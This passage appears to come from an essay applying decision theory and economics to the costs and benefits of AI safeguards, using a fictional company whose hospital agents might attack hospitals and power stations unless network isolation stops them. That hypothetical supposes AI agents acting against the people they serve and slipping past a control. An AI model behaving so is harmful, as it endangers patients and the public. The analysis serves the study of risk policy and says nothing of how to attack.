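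The jump from 4.9 to 29 percent occurs because longer lives can offset the lives at risk far better than money can. Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. The same is true on a small scale. The fictional attack would kill 6.8 people a year in expectation if the company relied on safety training alone. If the agents' work in hospitals saved ten patients a year, that benefit would outweigh the expected deaths even without counting the $500 million.

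But the 29 percent figure assumes that risky AI is the only way for people to get these longer lives. Jones notes that it may be better to delay using the technology until further work has made it safer. The 29 percent limit therefore doesn't justify accepting a risk that a few years of delay could reduce. Growiec and Prettner add that AI might increase other dangers, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen.

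### The case from people alive today

Some arguments for spending heavily on preventing extinction depend on counting all the people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this premise. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether it would be worth buying for the benefit of Americans alone.

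They estimate that the package would cost at most $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's chance of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $7 million, a low official figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

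The calculation uses cautious values for the price of a life and the discount rate. Its weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by claiming that, among the many possible worlds that fit our current evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They consider this a low bar, and their own estimate is five times higher. But the 0.1-point figure is still a judgement, and the package would fail the test for living Americans if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 points.

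AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result for the whole package doesn't show whether that part is worth funding. On the same assumptions, and counting all the benefits to Americans, $10 billion would be well spent if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a modest requirement if the risk from AI is anywhere near the survey estimates discussed earlier, although those estimates are weak evidence.

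### When the company cannot pay for the damage

The formula gives the right answer for the public only if L is the public's loss. If the fictional company is worth $2 billion, a purely self-interested management would set L to that amount, the most the company can lose, and get a break-even probability of 2.8 percent. At the mean chance of 0.68 percent, isolation saves the company only $12 million in expectation, so it will refuse to pay $50 million. On these numbers, any company worth less than about $8.2 billion would refuse a control that the public should want it to buy.

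The distortion grows with the size of the disaster. As an essay in Noema points out, once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes to fix this with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a company causes a small harm that it can pay for, and that harm is related to a disaster it could not pay for, the court would also charge it for the risk of the disaster. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

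In the fictional case, the expected harm is $68 million a year. A company worth $2 billion expects to pay only $13.6 million of it, leaving a gap of $54.4 million. Suppose the agents also have a 10 percent chance each year of briefly disrupting a single clinic. Punitive damages of $544 million for that incident would close the gap. If isolation prevented 90 percent of both kinds of event, it would save the company about $61 million a year in expected payments, so the company would buy it.

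This only works if the precautions that prevent the small incident also prevent the large one. The company might be able to spend $5 million on a filter that stops agents from disrupting clinics but does nothing about a coordinated attack. It would avoid $54 million in expected damages, but the public would be in as much danger of a disaster as before. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and answers that the damages should depend heavily on how strongly the risks of the small harm and the disaster are correlated. A court would have to estimate that correlation, along with the chance of the disaster.

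Some disasters may also happen without a smaller incident first. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does not work well for such risks. Even a real near miss, such as the one in AISI's tests, may cause no harm that a court could compensate.

A notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026) describes a broader version of the proposal, which adds strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would help even without near misses, because it raises the amount a company can pay and makes it pay for some of the risk in advance. More directly, a regulator can put the full $10 billion into the formula and require any control that passes.

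### When a guess decides the answer

The company buys isolation because it gives a weight of 0.2 to the possibility that its safety training has failed to carry over. If it lowered that weight to 0.15, the mean chance would fall to 0.54 percent, just below break-even, and it would not buy isolation. Nobody can tell which of these weights is better founded, so an analyst who knows which answer management wants can easily choose a weight that produces it.

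Larger models can be just as sensitive. In a simpler version of his model of growth and extinction, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, and that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare. The best choice is to use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but never to start if it is 2 percent. He says both percentages are made up.

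Defenders of the rule can reply that a company that refuses to calculate is still guessing. If it rejects isolation to save money, it is acting as though the chance were below 0.56 percent, and it is better to state that assumption openly so others can object. A wrong guess near the break-even point also adds little to the expected cost. At the mean of 0.68 percent, the two options differ in expected cost by only $11.2 million.

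The company can also use the rule to work out how much to pay for evidence. Suppose a test could reveal for certain whether the training had carried over. If it had, the company would skip isolation, at an expected cost of $10 million; if it hadn't, the company would buy isolation, at an expected cost of $80 million. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is $24 million, compared with $56.8 million for buying isolation without the test. The company should therefore pay up to $32.8 million for the test. The three billion clean test runs priced earlier at $300 million would cost far too much, but a smaller study of how the agents behave in unfamiliar situations might be worthwhile.

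That calculation still uses the weights 0.8 and 0.2. Someone who rejects them has no reason to accept the $32.8 million figure and would need a rule that doesn't use them.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose somebody estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that the fictional agents start a chain of events that kills everyone on Earth. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80,000 trillion, so the expected cost is $80 million, which is more than the $68 million for the attack on hospitals and power stations. If the chance were one in ten million, minimising expected cost would mean not deploying the agents, even behind isolation that removes 90 percent of the chance.

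Counting future people makes the problem worse. If extinction also prevented a trillion future lives and each counted for as much as a present one, a one-in-100-billion chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $100 million. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets a tiny enough chance of a vast enough outcome override any ordinary consideration. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

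One argument for ignoring such tiny chances is that nobody can estimate them. No test or track record could distinguish one in ten million from one in ten billion, and the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind the estimate is far greater than either. It may not even be clear whether a precaution raises or lowers the risk, since isolating agents might stop one from starting a catastrophe but also stop another from warning about one.

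There is also a political argument. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in the risk, and voters would not keep it in office. Shulman and Thornley's own test limits spending to roughly what living people would pay for their own safety.

However, it is hard to choose a probability below which risks can be ignored. A chance of 0.1 percent a year, spread over the fictional company's million runs, is about one in a billion per run. If the company ignored every chance below one in a million, it could ignore the attack by considering one run at a time. Measuring risk per year doesn't solve the problem, because 10,000 companies that each ignored a chance of one in ten million would together create a chance of one in 1,000.

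A cut-off also produces odd choices near the line. It would ignore a danger just below the line and fully count one just above it, even if the ignored danger would kill a million times as many people.

Another response is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, so that no stake is large enough to swamp everything else. Jones gives a reason to want one. If wealth can add to welfare without limit, then any chance of extinction short of certainty is worth taking for infinite consumption. He finds this conclusion unappealing. But a ceiling doesn't remove every strange result. When he keeps the ceiling, weights the future almost as heavily as the present and lets AI halve mortality, it becomes worth accepting an extinction risk of up to about 90 percent. (Under the conditions of Weitzman's theorem, a fat tail combined with risk aversion can even make the expected loss infinite.)

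The arithmetic of the one-in-a-billion example is less absurd than it looks, because it values the danger at one cent for each person on Earth, the ordinary price for so small a risk. But the one-in-a-billion figure has no basis. It seems better to leave out a chance because nobody can support it than because it is small. An engineer who can show that a component fails once in a billion hours has given a reason to count that chance, but someone who has only told a story has not.

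### More than one catastrophe

A control that passes the test by itself may not be worth buying alongside others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

One reason is that the costs come out of the same income. In the baseline of Jones's spending model, the best response to AI extinction risk costs 15.8 percent of GDP. If seven threats of that size were each priced as though it were the only one, the total would exceed GDP. Long before that point, people would be giving up food and housing instead of luxuries, and each further dollar would be a greater sacrifice than the last.

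The benefit of preventing one threat also depends on the others. Preventing an AI disaster is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill the same people soon afterwards, and worth more if the government has already dealt with the pandemic. Evaluating the threats separately misses this effect, which is negligible when the other risks are small, as Jones assumes, but not when several are large.

The fictional company could run into a version of the same problem. Suppose its agents posed eleven separate dangers and each justified a $50 million control. An analyst who checked the controls one at a time would approve all eleven, because each would pass the break-even test. But together they would cost $550 million, more than the $500 million in benefits from deploying the agents, so the company would do better not to deploy them.

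## How much should risk aversion add to the price?

Minimising expected cost treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than losing $10 million for certain. Many companies would rather take the certain loss, which is also why they buy insurance even though premiums usually exceed the average payout. The amount a risk-averse decision-maker should add to the expected loss depends mostly on what share of their wealth those bearing the loss would lose.

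### Diminishing marginal utility

Economists usually explain risk aversion by diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Losing half your wealth is therefore more than fifty times as bad as losing 1 percent of it.

The most common way to put numbers on this is a utility function with constant relative risk aversion,

U(c) = c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

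where c is wealth or consumption and γ measures how risk-averse the person is. "Relative" means that losing a given share of wealth feels the same to rich and poor. When γ is 2, the function becomes U(c) = −1/c.

Set present wealth to 1, and suppose a failure with a small chance p would destroy a share l of it. Utility would fall from −1 to −1/(1 − l), a drop of l/(1 − l). At present wealth, one unit of utility is worth one unit of wealth, so removing the danger is worth about p × l/(1 − l). The expected loss is only p × l. Dividing the first by the second gives the multiplier on expected loss:

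1/(1 − l).

The $10 billion loss is half the wealth of a company worth $20 billion. Such a company should pay twice the expected loss, which lowers its break-even probability for isolation from 0.56 to 0.28 percent.

| Wealth of whoever bears the $10 billion loss | Share lost | Multiplier | Break-even probability for isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | 1.01 | 0.55% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 1.11 | 0.50% |
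| $20 billion | 50% | 2 | 0.28% |
| $12.5 billion | 80% | 5 | 0.11% |
| $11 billion | 91% | 11 | 0.05% |

The $20 billion company still buys isolation at the mean chance of 0.68 percent and still refuses it at 0.1 percent. Risk aversion changes its choice only if its estimate of the chance is between 0.28 and 0.56 percent. The $11 billion company would buy isolation even at 0.1 percent.

A γ of 2 is a reasonable round number, perhaps slightly high. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* reports that experiments tend to find values around 1, that a study of British insurance markets found about 1.5, and that people making private decisions often behave as if γ were above 10. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) cites a survey of experts with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35. For other values of γ (except exactly 1), the multiplier is [(1 − l)^(1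 − γ) − 1]/[(γ − 1)l]. When half of wealth is at stake, it is about 1.4 for γ near 1, 1.7 for γ = 1.5, and more than 100 for γ = 10. Unless the loss is close to total, choosing among the values economists commonly use therefore matters less than choosing whose wealth to count.

Even mild risk aversion can more than double what a household would pay to remove a risk. In an example from the OECD, a household has 100 to spend and faces a 20 percent chance of a flood that would leave it with 10. The expected damage is 18, but with a coefficient of risk aversion (γ) of only 1.2, the household would pay 42.5 to remove the risk. The example follows the method of Kind and colleagues, who argue in *Accounting for risk aversion, income distribution and social welfare in cost-benefit analysis* that the usual practice of valuing flood protection by expected damage measures money instead of well-being.

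### Whose wealth counts?

A company's owners may be much less exposed to a loss than the company is. Suppose each shareholder of the $20 billion company has 1 percent of their savings in it. A $10 billion loss costs them half of that stake, or 0.5 percent of their savings, so the multiplier is 1.005. The doubled price suits a founder whose savings are all in the company, but not a pension fund.

For a company worth $2 billion, the formula gives an infinite price, because the attack would wipe out the company. But shareholders with 1 percent of their savings in it would lose only that 1 percent, which gives a multiplier of 1.01. Risk aversion therefore does little to make a company with diversified owners pay for damage that exceeds its value.

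A government has even more people to share the loss. *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (Arrow and Lind, 1970) argues that a government can ignore risk aversion when it spreads a project's gains and losses over many taxpayers. Splitting a risk between two people halves the amount each could lose and quarters each person's variance, so together they bear half the original cost of the risk. As the number of people grows, the total cost shrinks towards zero. For a country with a yearly income of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, a $10 billion loss has a multiplier of 1.0003.

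The Arrow-Lind theorem needs conditions that a severe AI failure may not meet. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list three of them: the government takes all the gains and pays all the losses, the returns are independent of people's other income, and each person's share becomes negligible as the population grows. They conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances.

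Foldes and Rees object that some losses fall on small groups. If the $10 billion fell on ten million households with $200,000 each, every household would lose 0.5 percent of its wealth, and the multiplier would be 1.005. If it fell on only 100,000 of them, each would lose half its wealth, and the multiplier would be 2. The government could bring the multiplier back to 1.005 by compensating the victims, but a company's analyst shouldn't assume it will. Foldes and Rees also point out that each person's benefit from a public good doesn't shrink as more people share it. A reliable power grid is partly a public good.

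The independence condition also looks doubtful, because an attack on the power supply would make the whole country poorer just when people had to bear its direct costs. Baumstark and Gollier argue in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (2014) that the theorem covers only risks unrelated to economic fluctuations, and that governments were wrong to apply it more widely.

A control that pays off in bad years can be worth buying even if it loses money on average. The OECD describes a farmer whose flood defences cost £100 in a dry year and bring a net gain of £350 in a flood. Floods happen one year in five, so the defences lose £10 a year on average. But the farmer's other income is lowest in flood years, so the defences are worthwhile if the farmer's risk aversion (γ) is about 0.9 or more. Network isolation would also pay off when incomes are low if an attack would cause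 a recession.

Cai describes climate models in which greater risk aversion can raise or lower the price of carbon when future economic growth is uncertain, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. In the same models, greater risk aversion always raises the price when the danger is an irreversible tipping point. A severe AI failure is more like a tipping point than an ordinary fluctuation in growth.

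Shared causes can raise the multiplier. If 1,000 companies use copies of one model and all suffer a $10 billion attack in the same year, the loss is $10 trillion, a third of the country's income, and the multiplier is 1.5. An analyst who studied each company separately would have used a multiplier of almost exactly 1 for each.

All of this treats the $10 billion as a financial loss, which is right for a company that must pay it in damages. But 1,000 deaths do not make a country $10 billion poorer as a destroyed power station would, and the value of a statistical life already reflects how much people dislike risks to their own lives. The diminishing marginal utility of money therefore can't justify the way some limits on accidents with many deaths treat 1,000 deaths together as worse than 1,000 separate ones.

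### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The multiplier 1/(1 − l) grows without limit as the loss l approaches 100 percent. It is 10 for a loss of 90 percent, 100 for 99 percent and 1,000 for 99.9 percent. Whether the total price is finite depends on how quickly the worst losses become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that destroys 90 percent of the world's wealth, and smaller chances of disasters that destroy 99, 99.9 and 99.99 percent. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, the price of removing each danger, as a share of present wealth, is p × l/(1 − l), where p is the disaster's probability and l is the share of wealth it destroys.

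| Share of wealth lost | Price if each step is 100 times rarer | Price if each step is 10 times rarer | Price if each step is half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 1% | 25% |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 1% | 125% |

If each step is 100 times rarer, the prices add up to about 1 percent of wealth, and an analyst can ignore the later rows. If each step is only ten times rarer, every new row adds another 1 percent and the total keeps growing. If each step is half as likely, the prices rise rapidly from row to row. The figure of 125 percent of wealth comes from a formula for small payments. Nobody can pay that much, so it means that people would give up nearly everything they have.

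The economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to expect something like the last column. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much present consumption a person would give up for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. The answer is large if the person might be desperately poor by then. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. With present consumption set to 1, the person would give up

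β × exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2),

where β is the weight they put on the future. This is finite.

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, which can't rule out very large values. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a large s falls only as a power of s, while the exponential term grows faster than any power, so the average of that term over all possible values of s is infinite. More observations make large values less likely, but the average stays infinite for any finite number of them, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

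The theorem has three main assumptions. As consumption approaches zero, relative risk aversion must stay above some positive level, so that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. The evidence must leave the spread of outcomes uncertain and set no upper bound on it. The total damage must also have no limit. Weitzman accepts that the problem goes away if a risk can affect only a small part of a society's wealth.

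The fictional attack kills 1,000 people and stops, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem might apply to an AI failure that could spread until it destroyed civilisation, if nobody could say how far it would go.

An infinite price doesn't help much in choosing between safeguards. If isolation removes 90 percent of an infinite expected loss, the remaining loss is still infinite, so the company can't show that isolation made it better off. Under this calculation, only an option that eliminates the danger completely is clearly better.

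Weitzman makes the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which people die. The minimum depends on how much people would pay to avoid death or the end of civilisation. If they would pay λ times their yearly consumption and γ is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 for an individual life, which gives a minimum of about 1 percent. If the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 0.1 percent.

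The choice of cap makes a large difference. To remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst outcome, people would give up 9 percent of their consumption when λ is 100 and 50 percent when it is 1,000. Weitzman concedes that any cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing the cap. His main conclusion is that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that cuts off the worst outcomes should not reassure anyone until its author has defended the cutoff.

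### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, disputed both the utility function and the fat tail. In a draft of his reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, the world should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. This is the fanaticism described earlier. Nordhaus also prefers a ceiling, which makes the loss of everything extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

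He also shows that a fat tail isn't enough by itself. Suppose the chance of keeping less than a share x of present consumption falls in proportion to x^a as x gets small. The expected loss of utility is then finite if γ is less than a + 1. The table above uses a γ of 2, so its middle column, where a is exactly 1, lies on the boundary. The tail in Weitzman's model is fatter than any of these because the logarithm of consumption itself has a fat tail.

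Nordhaus estimated a from economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for declines in output of at least about 15 percent, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. He concluded that if a is 3, the result is infinite only when γ is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This is useful evidence about wars and collapses in commodity prices, but weaker evidence about the end of civilisation. The most extreme data all come from Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them. Outside trade and aid could not limit the losses from a disaster that struck every country at once, and there is no record from which to estimate the tail of those losses.

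Nordhaus also argues that scientists can sometimes cap the uncertain quantity. From ice cores covering 400,000 years, he derived an upper limit of around 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. With that limit, the expected loss is finite. A similar cap for AI would have to come from knowing what a failure could physically reach. The damage an agent can do is limited if it controls one hospital's computers, but it is much harder to name a limit for an AI system with access to weapons, laboratories and power grids.

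Nordhaus (2011) concluded in the published version of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when benefit-cost analysis applies. In the same journal symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technical details.

The two economists disagree less than the word "infinite" suggests, since both think rare extremes can matter a great deal. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists call extremely unlikely (a chance of up to 5 percent). *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model and found that the results depended strongly on the tail, though the weight given to future generations could also matter.

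A practical test is to keep adding worse and rarer outcomes and see whether the decision keeps changing. Nordhaus's example is a building code for earthquakes. If planners consider the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000, the safe distance from the fault may soon stop growing. If it never does, the code depends on an arbitrary cut-off for how rare an earthquake to consider.

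The fictional company could fail this test. Suppose there is also a 1 in a million chance that its agents destroy 90 percent of a $30 trillion economy. The expected loss is $27 million, and the multiplier of 10 raises it to $270 million, enough to justify isolation even without counting the hospital attack. A 1 in 10 million chance of a 99 percent loss would add another $297 million. Risk aversion greatly increases the effect of these guesses on the result, although they are no more accurate than before.

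### Pricing the worst years

Some rules give extra weight to bad outcomes directly, regardless of anyone's wealth. Banks have long used one such rule, value at risk. The 99 percent value at risk is the loss that a company will not exceed in 99 years out of 100.

If the fictional company's chance of suffering an attack is 0.1 or 0.68 percent, both below the 1 percent cutoff, its value at risk from an attack is zero and it has no reason to buy isolation. At 3 percent, its value at risk jumps to $10 billion, and it buys isolation to bring the chance back below 1 percent. It would make the same choices if the attack killed a million people instead of 1,000.

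Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that choosing by value at risk is the same as ignoring outcomes with a total probability up to a fixed limit, chosen to make the worst remaining outcome as mild as possible, and then preparing for that outcome. This is why, with a 1 percent limit, the company ignores the attack and prepares for an ordinary year.

Like the probability cut-offs discussed earlier, value at risk can miss a danger split into small parts. If ten companies each have an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing an attack, each one's value at risk is zero. Together they have a 4.9 percent chance of causing at least one attack, and their joint value at risk is at least $10 billion.

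Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids the first problem by averaging the losses in the worst years. If the chance of an attack is p, and p is below 1 percent, the worst 1 percent of years includes every year with an attack and some years without one. The average loss in those years is

(p/1%) × L = 100 × pL.

CVaR is 100 times the expected loss while p, the annual probability of an attack, is below 1 percent. Once p reaches 1 percent, all of the worst 1 percent of years have an attack, so CVaR stays at $10 billion.

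| Option | CVaR at a 0.1% chance | CVaR at 0.68% | CVaR at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with safety training only | $1 billion | $6.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Deploy behind network isolation | $150 million | $730 million | $3.05 billion |
| Do not deploy | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

At 0.1 percent, the company buys isolation, which it would not do if it were minimizing expected cost. At 0.68 percent, it doesn't deploy the agents at all. It switches from buying isolation to not deploying at 0.45 percent, because above that level the attacks that get past isolation still cost too much.

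These results depend heavily on the 1 percent cut-off. If the company averages over the worst 5 percent of years, the multiplier is 20, and when the chance of an attack is 0.68 percent, isolation costs $186 million and is better than not deploying. If it averages over the worst 0.1 percent, it refuses to deploy even when the chance of an attack is only 0.1 percent. A regulator who requires CVaR without a reason for the cut-off is in effect deciding arbitrarily whether the company deploys.

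The results also depend on how many companies one considers together. If each of the 1,000 companies with a mean chance of 0.68 percent applies the rule separately, none deploys, and together they forgo $500 billion. If they all deployed with isolation instead, they would pay $50 billion and could expect 0.68 attacks in total, or 680 deaths. Refusing to deploy therefore costs an extra $450 billion to prevent 680 expected deaths, about $660 million per death.

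A regulator who applied CVaR to all 1,000 companies at once would reach a different answer if their failures were independent. With isolation, the worst 1 percent of years would average about 3.6 attacks. The total cost of those attacks and the $50 billion for isolation would be $86 billion, far less than the $500 billion cost of not deploying. But if all the agents were copies of one model and failed together, the total would be $730 billion, and the regulator would forbid deployment. CVaR is most useful at this level, where it can distinguish many separate accidents from one shared disaster.

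### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a less drastic way to give weight to bad outcomes. In her theory, people can care about both how good each possible outcome of a choice is and how spread out the outcomes are. Two people might value every sum of money identically and still disagree about whether to gamble, because one cares more about the worst case.

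One way to value a choice with two possible outcomes is to take the value of the worse one and add r(x) times the improvement from getting the better one. Here x is the chance of getting the better outcome, and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might have r(x) = x².

If the chance of an attack is p, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − p, and this person gives the good outcome a weight of (1 − p)². The attack gets the rest:

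1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

For small p, this is almost exactly 2p. A chance of 0.68 percent counts as about 1.36 percent, and the break-even probability for isolation falls to 0.28 percent. The $20 billion company got the same figure from diminishing marginal utility, but Buchak's doubling doesn't depend on the company's size. The doubling doesn't stop the company from deploying behind isolation, even at 3 percent.

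Critics object that people who follow this rule can make inconsistent plans. Suppose a customer has an 89 percent chance of canceling an order. If the customer cancels, the company earns $100 million from another customer. If the order goes ahead, a cautious design earns $100 million for certain, while a bold design has a 10 in 11 chance of earning $140 million and otherwise earns nothing.

Before the company knows whether the order will go ahead, the cautious design guarantees $100 million. The bold design carries a 1 percent chance of earning nothing and, with r(x) = x², is worth only $98.4 million, so the company prefers the cautious design. If it learns that the order is going ahead, the bold design is worth (10/11)² × $140 million, or about $116 million, and the company prefers that one. If it learns that the customer has canceled, the two designs earn the same. The company therefore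 prefers the cautious design now, even though nothing it could learn about the order would give it a reason to. It would pay up to $1.6 million to avoid hearing the news before choosing.

This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an option if an event happened, and have no preference if it didn't, you should choose that option before you know. Buchak replies that the principle assumes without argument that people shouldn't care about the gamble as a whole. The cautious design offers a guarantee that you can't see by looking at each possibility separately. She accepts that people who care about the whole gamble may sometimes have reason to turn down free evidence, but argues that they can be rational if they foresee their later choices or stick to a plan.

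Her reply is more convincing for a regulator than for the company. A regulator can publish a rule and bind itself to it, while a company that reviews its safeguards every month will repeatedly be tempted to change its plan. The objection also applies to CVaR, which weights outcomes by rank in a more extreme way. The choice of r also matters, because squaring doubles the weight of a small chance and cubing triples it. Buchak's theory leaves that choice to the person taking the risk, but most of the people the agents might kill have no say in the company's decision.

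## What do minimax and minimax regret recommend?

Every rule so far needs a probability for the attack. Minimax and minimax regret don't, so they may appeal to a company that distrusts its own weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But if the company applies minimax directly to what might happen, it won't deploy the agents, and if it has to deploy them, it won't isolate them. If it instead applies either rule to its range of probabilities, it will buy isolation.

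### The rules of Wald and Savage

Both rules start from a list of options and a list of states, meaning the ways the world might turn out to be. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the standard definitions in terms of gains, and they carry over easily to losses. Write ℓ(c, s) for the loss from option c in state s. The rule that the statistician Abraham Wald studied is to choose the option c with the smallest value of

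max over s of ℓ(c, s),

which is the option's worst loss.

Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst state. He suggested comparing each option with the best one available in the same state. The difference is the option's regret,

ℓ(c, s) − min over d of ℓ(d, s),

and under minimax regret you choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option can have a terrible worst case and no regret in it, if every other option would have turned out just as badly.

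The fictional case needs three states: the agents never attempt an attack, they attempt one that isolation would stop, or they attempt one that would get past isolation.

| Option | No attack attempted | Attack that isolation would stop | Attack that gets past isolation | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with safety training only | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $9.95 billion |
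| Deploy behind network isolation | $50 million | $50 million | $10.05 billion | $10.05 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Do not deploy | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

Minimax and minimax regret both recommend not deploying the agents. They disagree if the company has already decided to deploy and is only choosing whether to pay for isolation. Minimax then recommends safety training alone, because the worst-case loss is $10 billion without isolation and $10.05 billion with it, while minimax regret recommends adding isolation.

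### Why minimax rejects an imperfect safeguard

This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the case. Suppose a control costs C and makes a loss of L less likely, but not impossible. If the control fails, the company loses L + C, whereas its worst loss without the control is L. A company using minimax would therefore refuse a control that cost one dollar and stopped 99.9999 percent of attacks.

Under minimax, the company would pay for a control that reduced the worst loss. If it could connect its agents to so few hospitals that no attack could kill more than 500 people, the worst loss would fall by $5 billion, and minimax would justify spending almost that much. Minimax is a reasonable way to compare controls that limit damage, but most safeguards against AI failures work mainly by making the failure less likely.

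The result also depends on one column of the table, the attack that gets past isolation. An analyst who assumed that isolation always works would leave that column out. The worst loss with isolation would then be $50 million, and isolation would beat both other options. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary a lot with the list of states, even if the options and the decision rule stay the same. To use minimax, the company doesn't have to estimate how often isolation fails, but it does have to decide whether isolation can fail, and almost any honest engineer will say that it can.

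If the company has to deploy, minimax regret recommends buying isolation. The most the company can regret about buying it is the $50 million price, while the most it can regret about refusing is $9.95 billion, because isolation might have stopped the attack. But the rule would also recommend any control that cost less than half of the loss, here $5 billion, even if the control would stop only one attack in a thousand. Like minimax, minimax regret completely ignores the chance of an attack, but it errs towards buying too much instead of too little.

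### Harsanyi's objection

When applied to outcomes, minimax and minimax regret both rule out deploying the agents if the company has the option not to, even if the chance of an attack is one in a trillion.

The economist John Harsanyi made this sort of example famous in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had argued that people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their place in it would use maximin. Harsanyi applies the rule to someone in New York who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the plane and however good the job. Someone who followed maximin could also never cross a street or drive over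 a bridge.

Harsanyi argues that maximin goes wrong because it violates continuity. A crash should matter less to the decision as its probability approaches zero, but under maximin it matters just as much until the probability is exactly zero. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but says this happens only where maximising expected utility would lead to the same decision or one almost as good. In the fictional case, both rules lead to not deploying only if the chance of an attack is above 45 percent.

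This is a strong objection to using minimax when the probabilities are known, as they roughly are for plane crashes. Whether it applies when nobody knows them is less clear. Harsanyi thought a rational person could always assign some probability and act on it. Someone who denies this can agree that the New Yorker should take the plane and still think a new kind of AI agent calls for a different rule.

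### Applying the rules to probabilities

The company believes that the chance of an attack is between 0.1 and 3 percent, but can't say where in that range it falls. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) provides a rule for this situation. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under each distribution, and judges the option by the lowest result. For a company that counts only costs, this means choosing the option whose highest expected cost is lowest.

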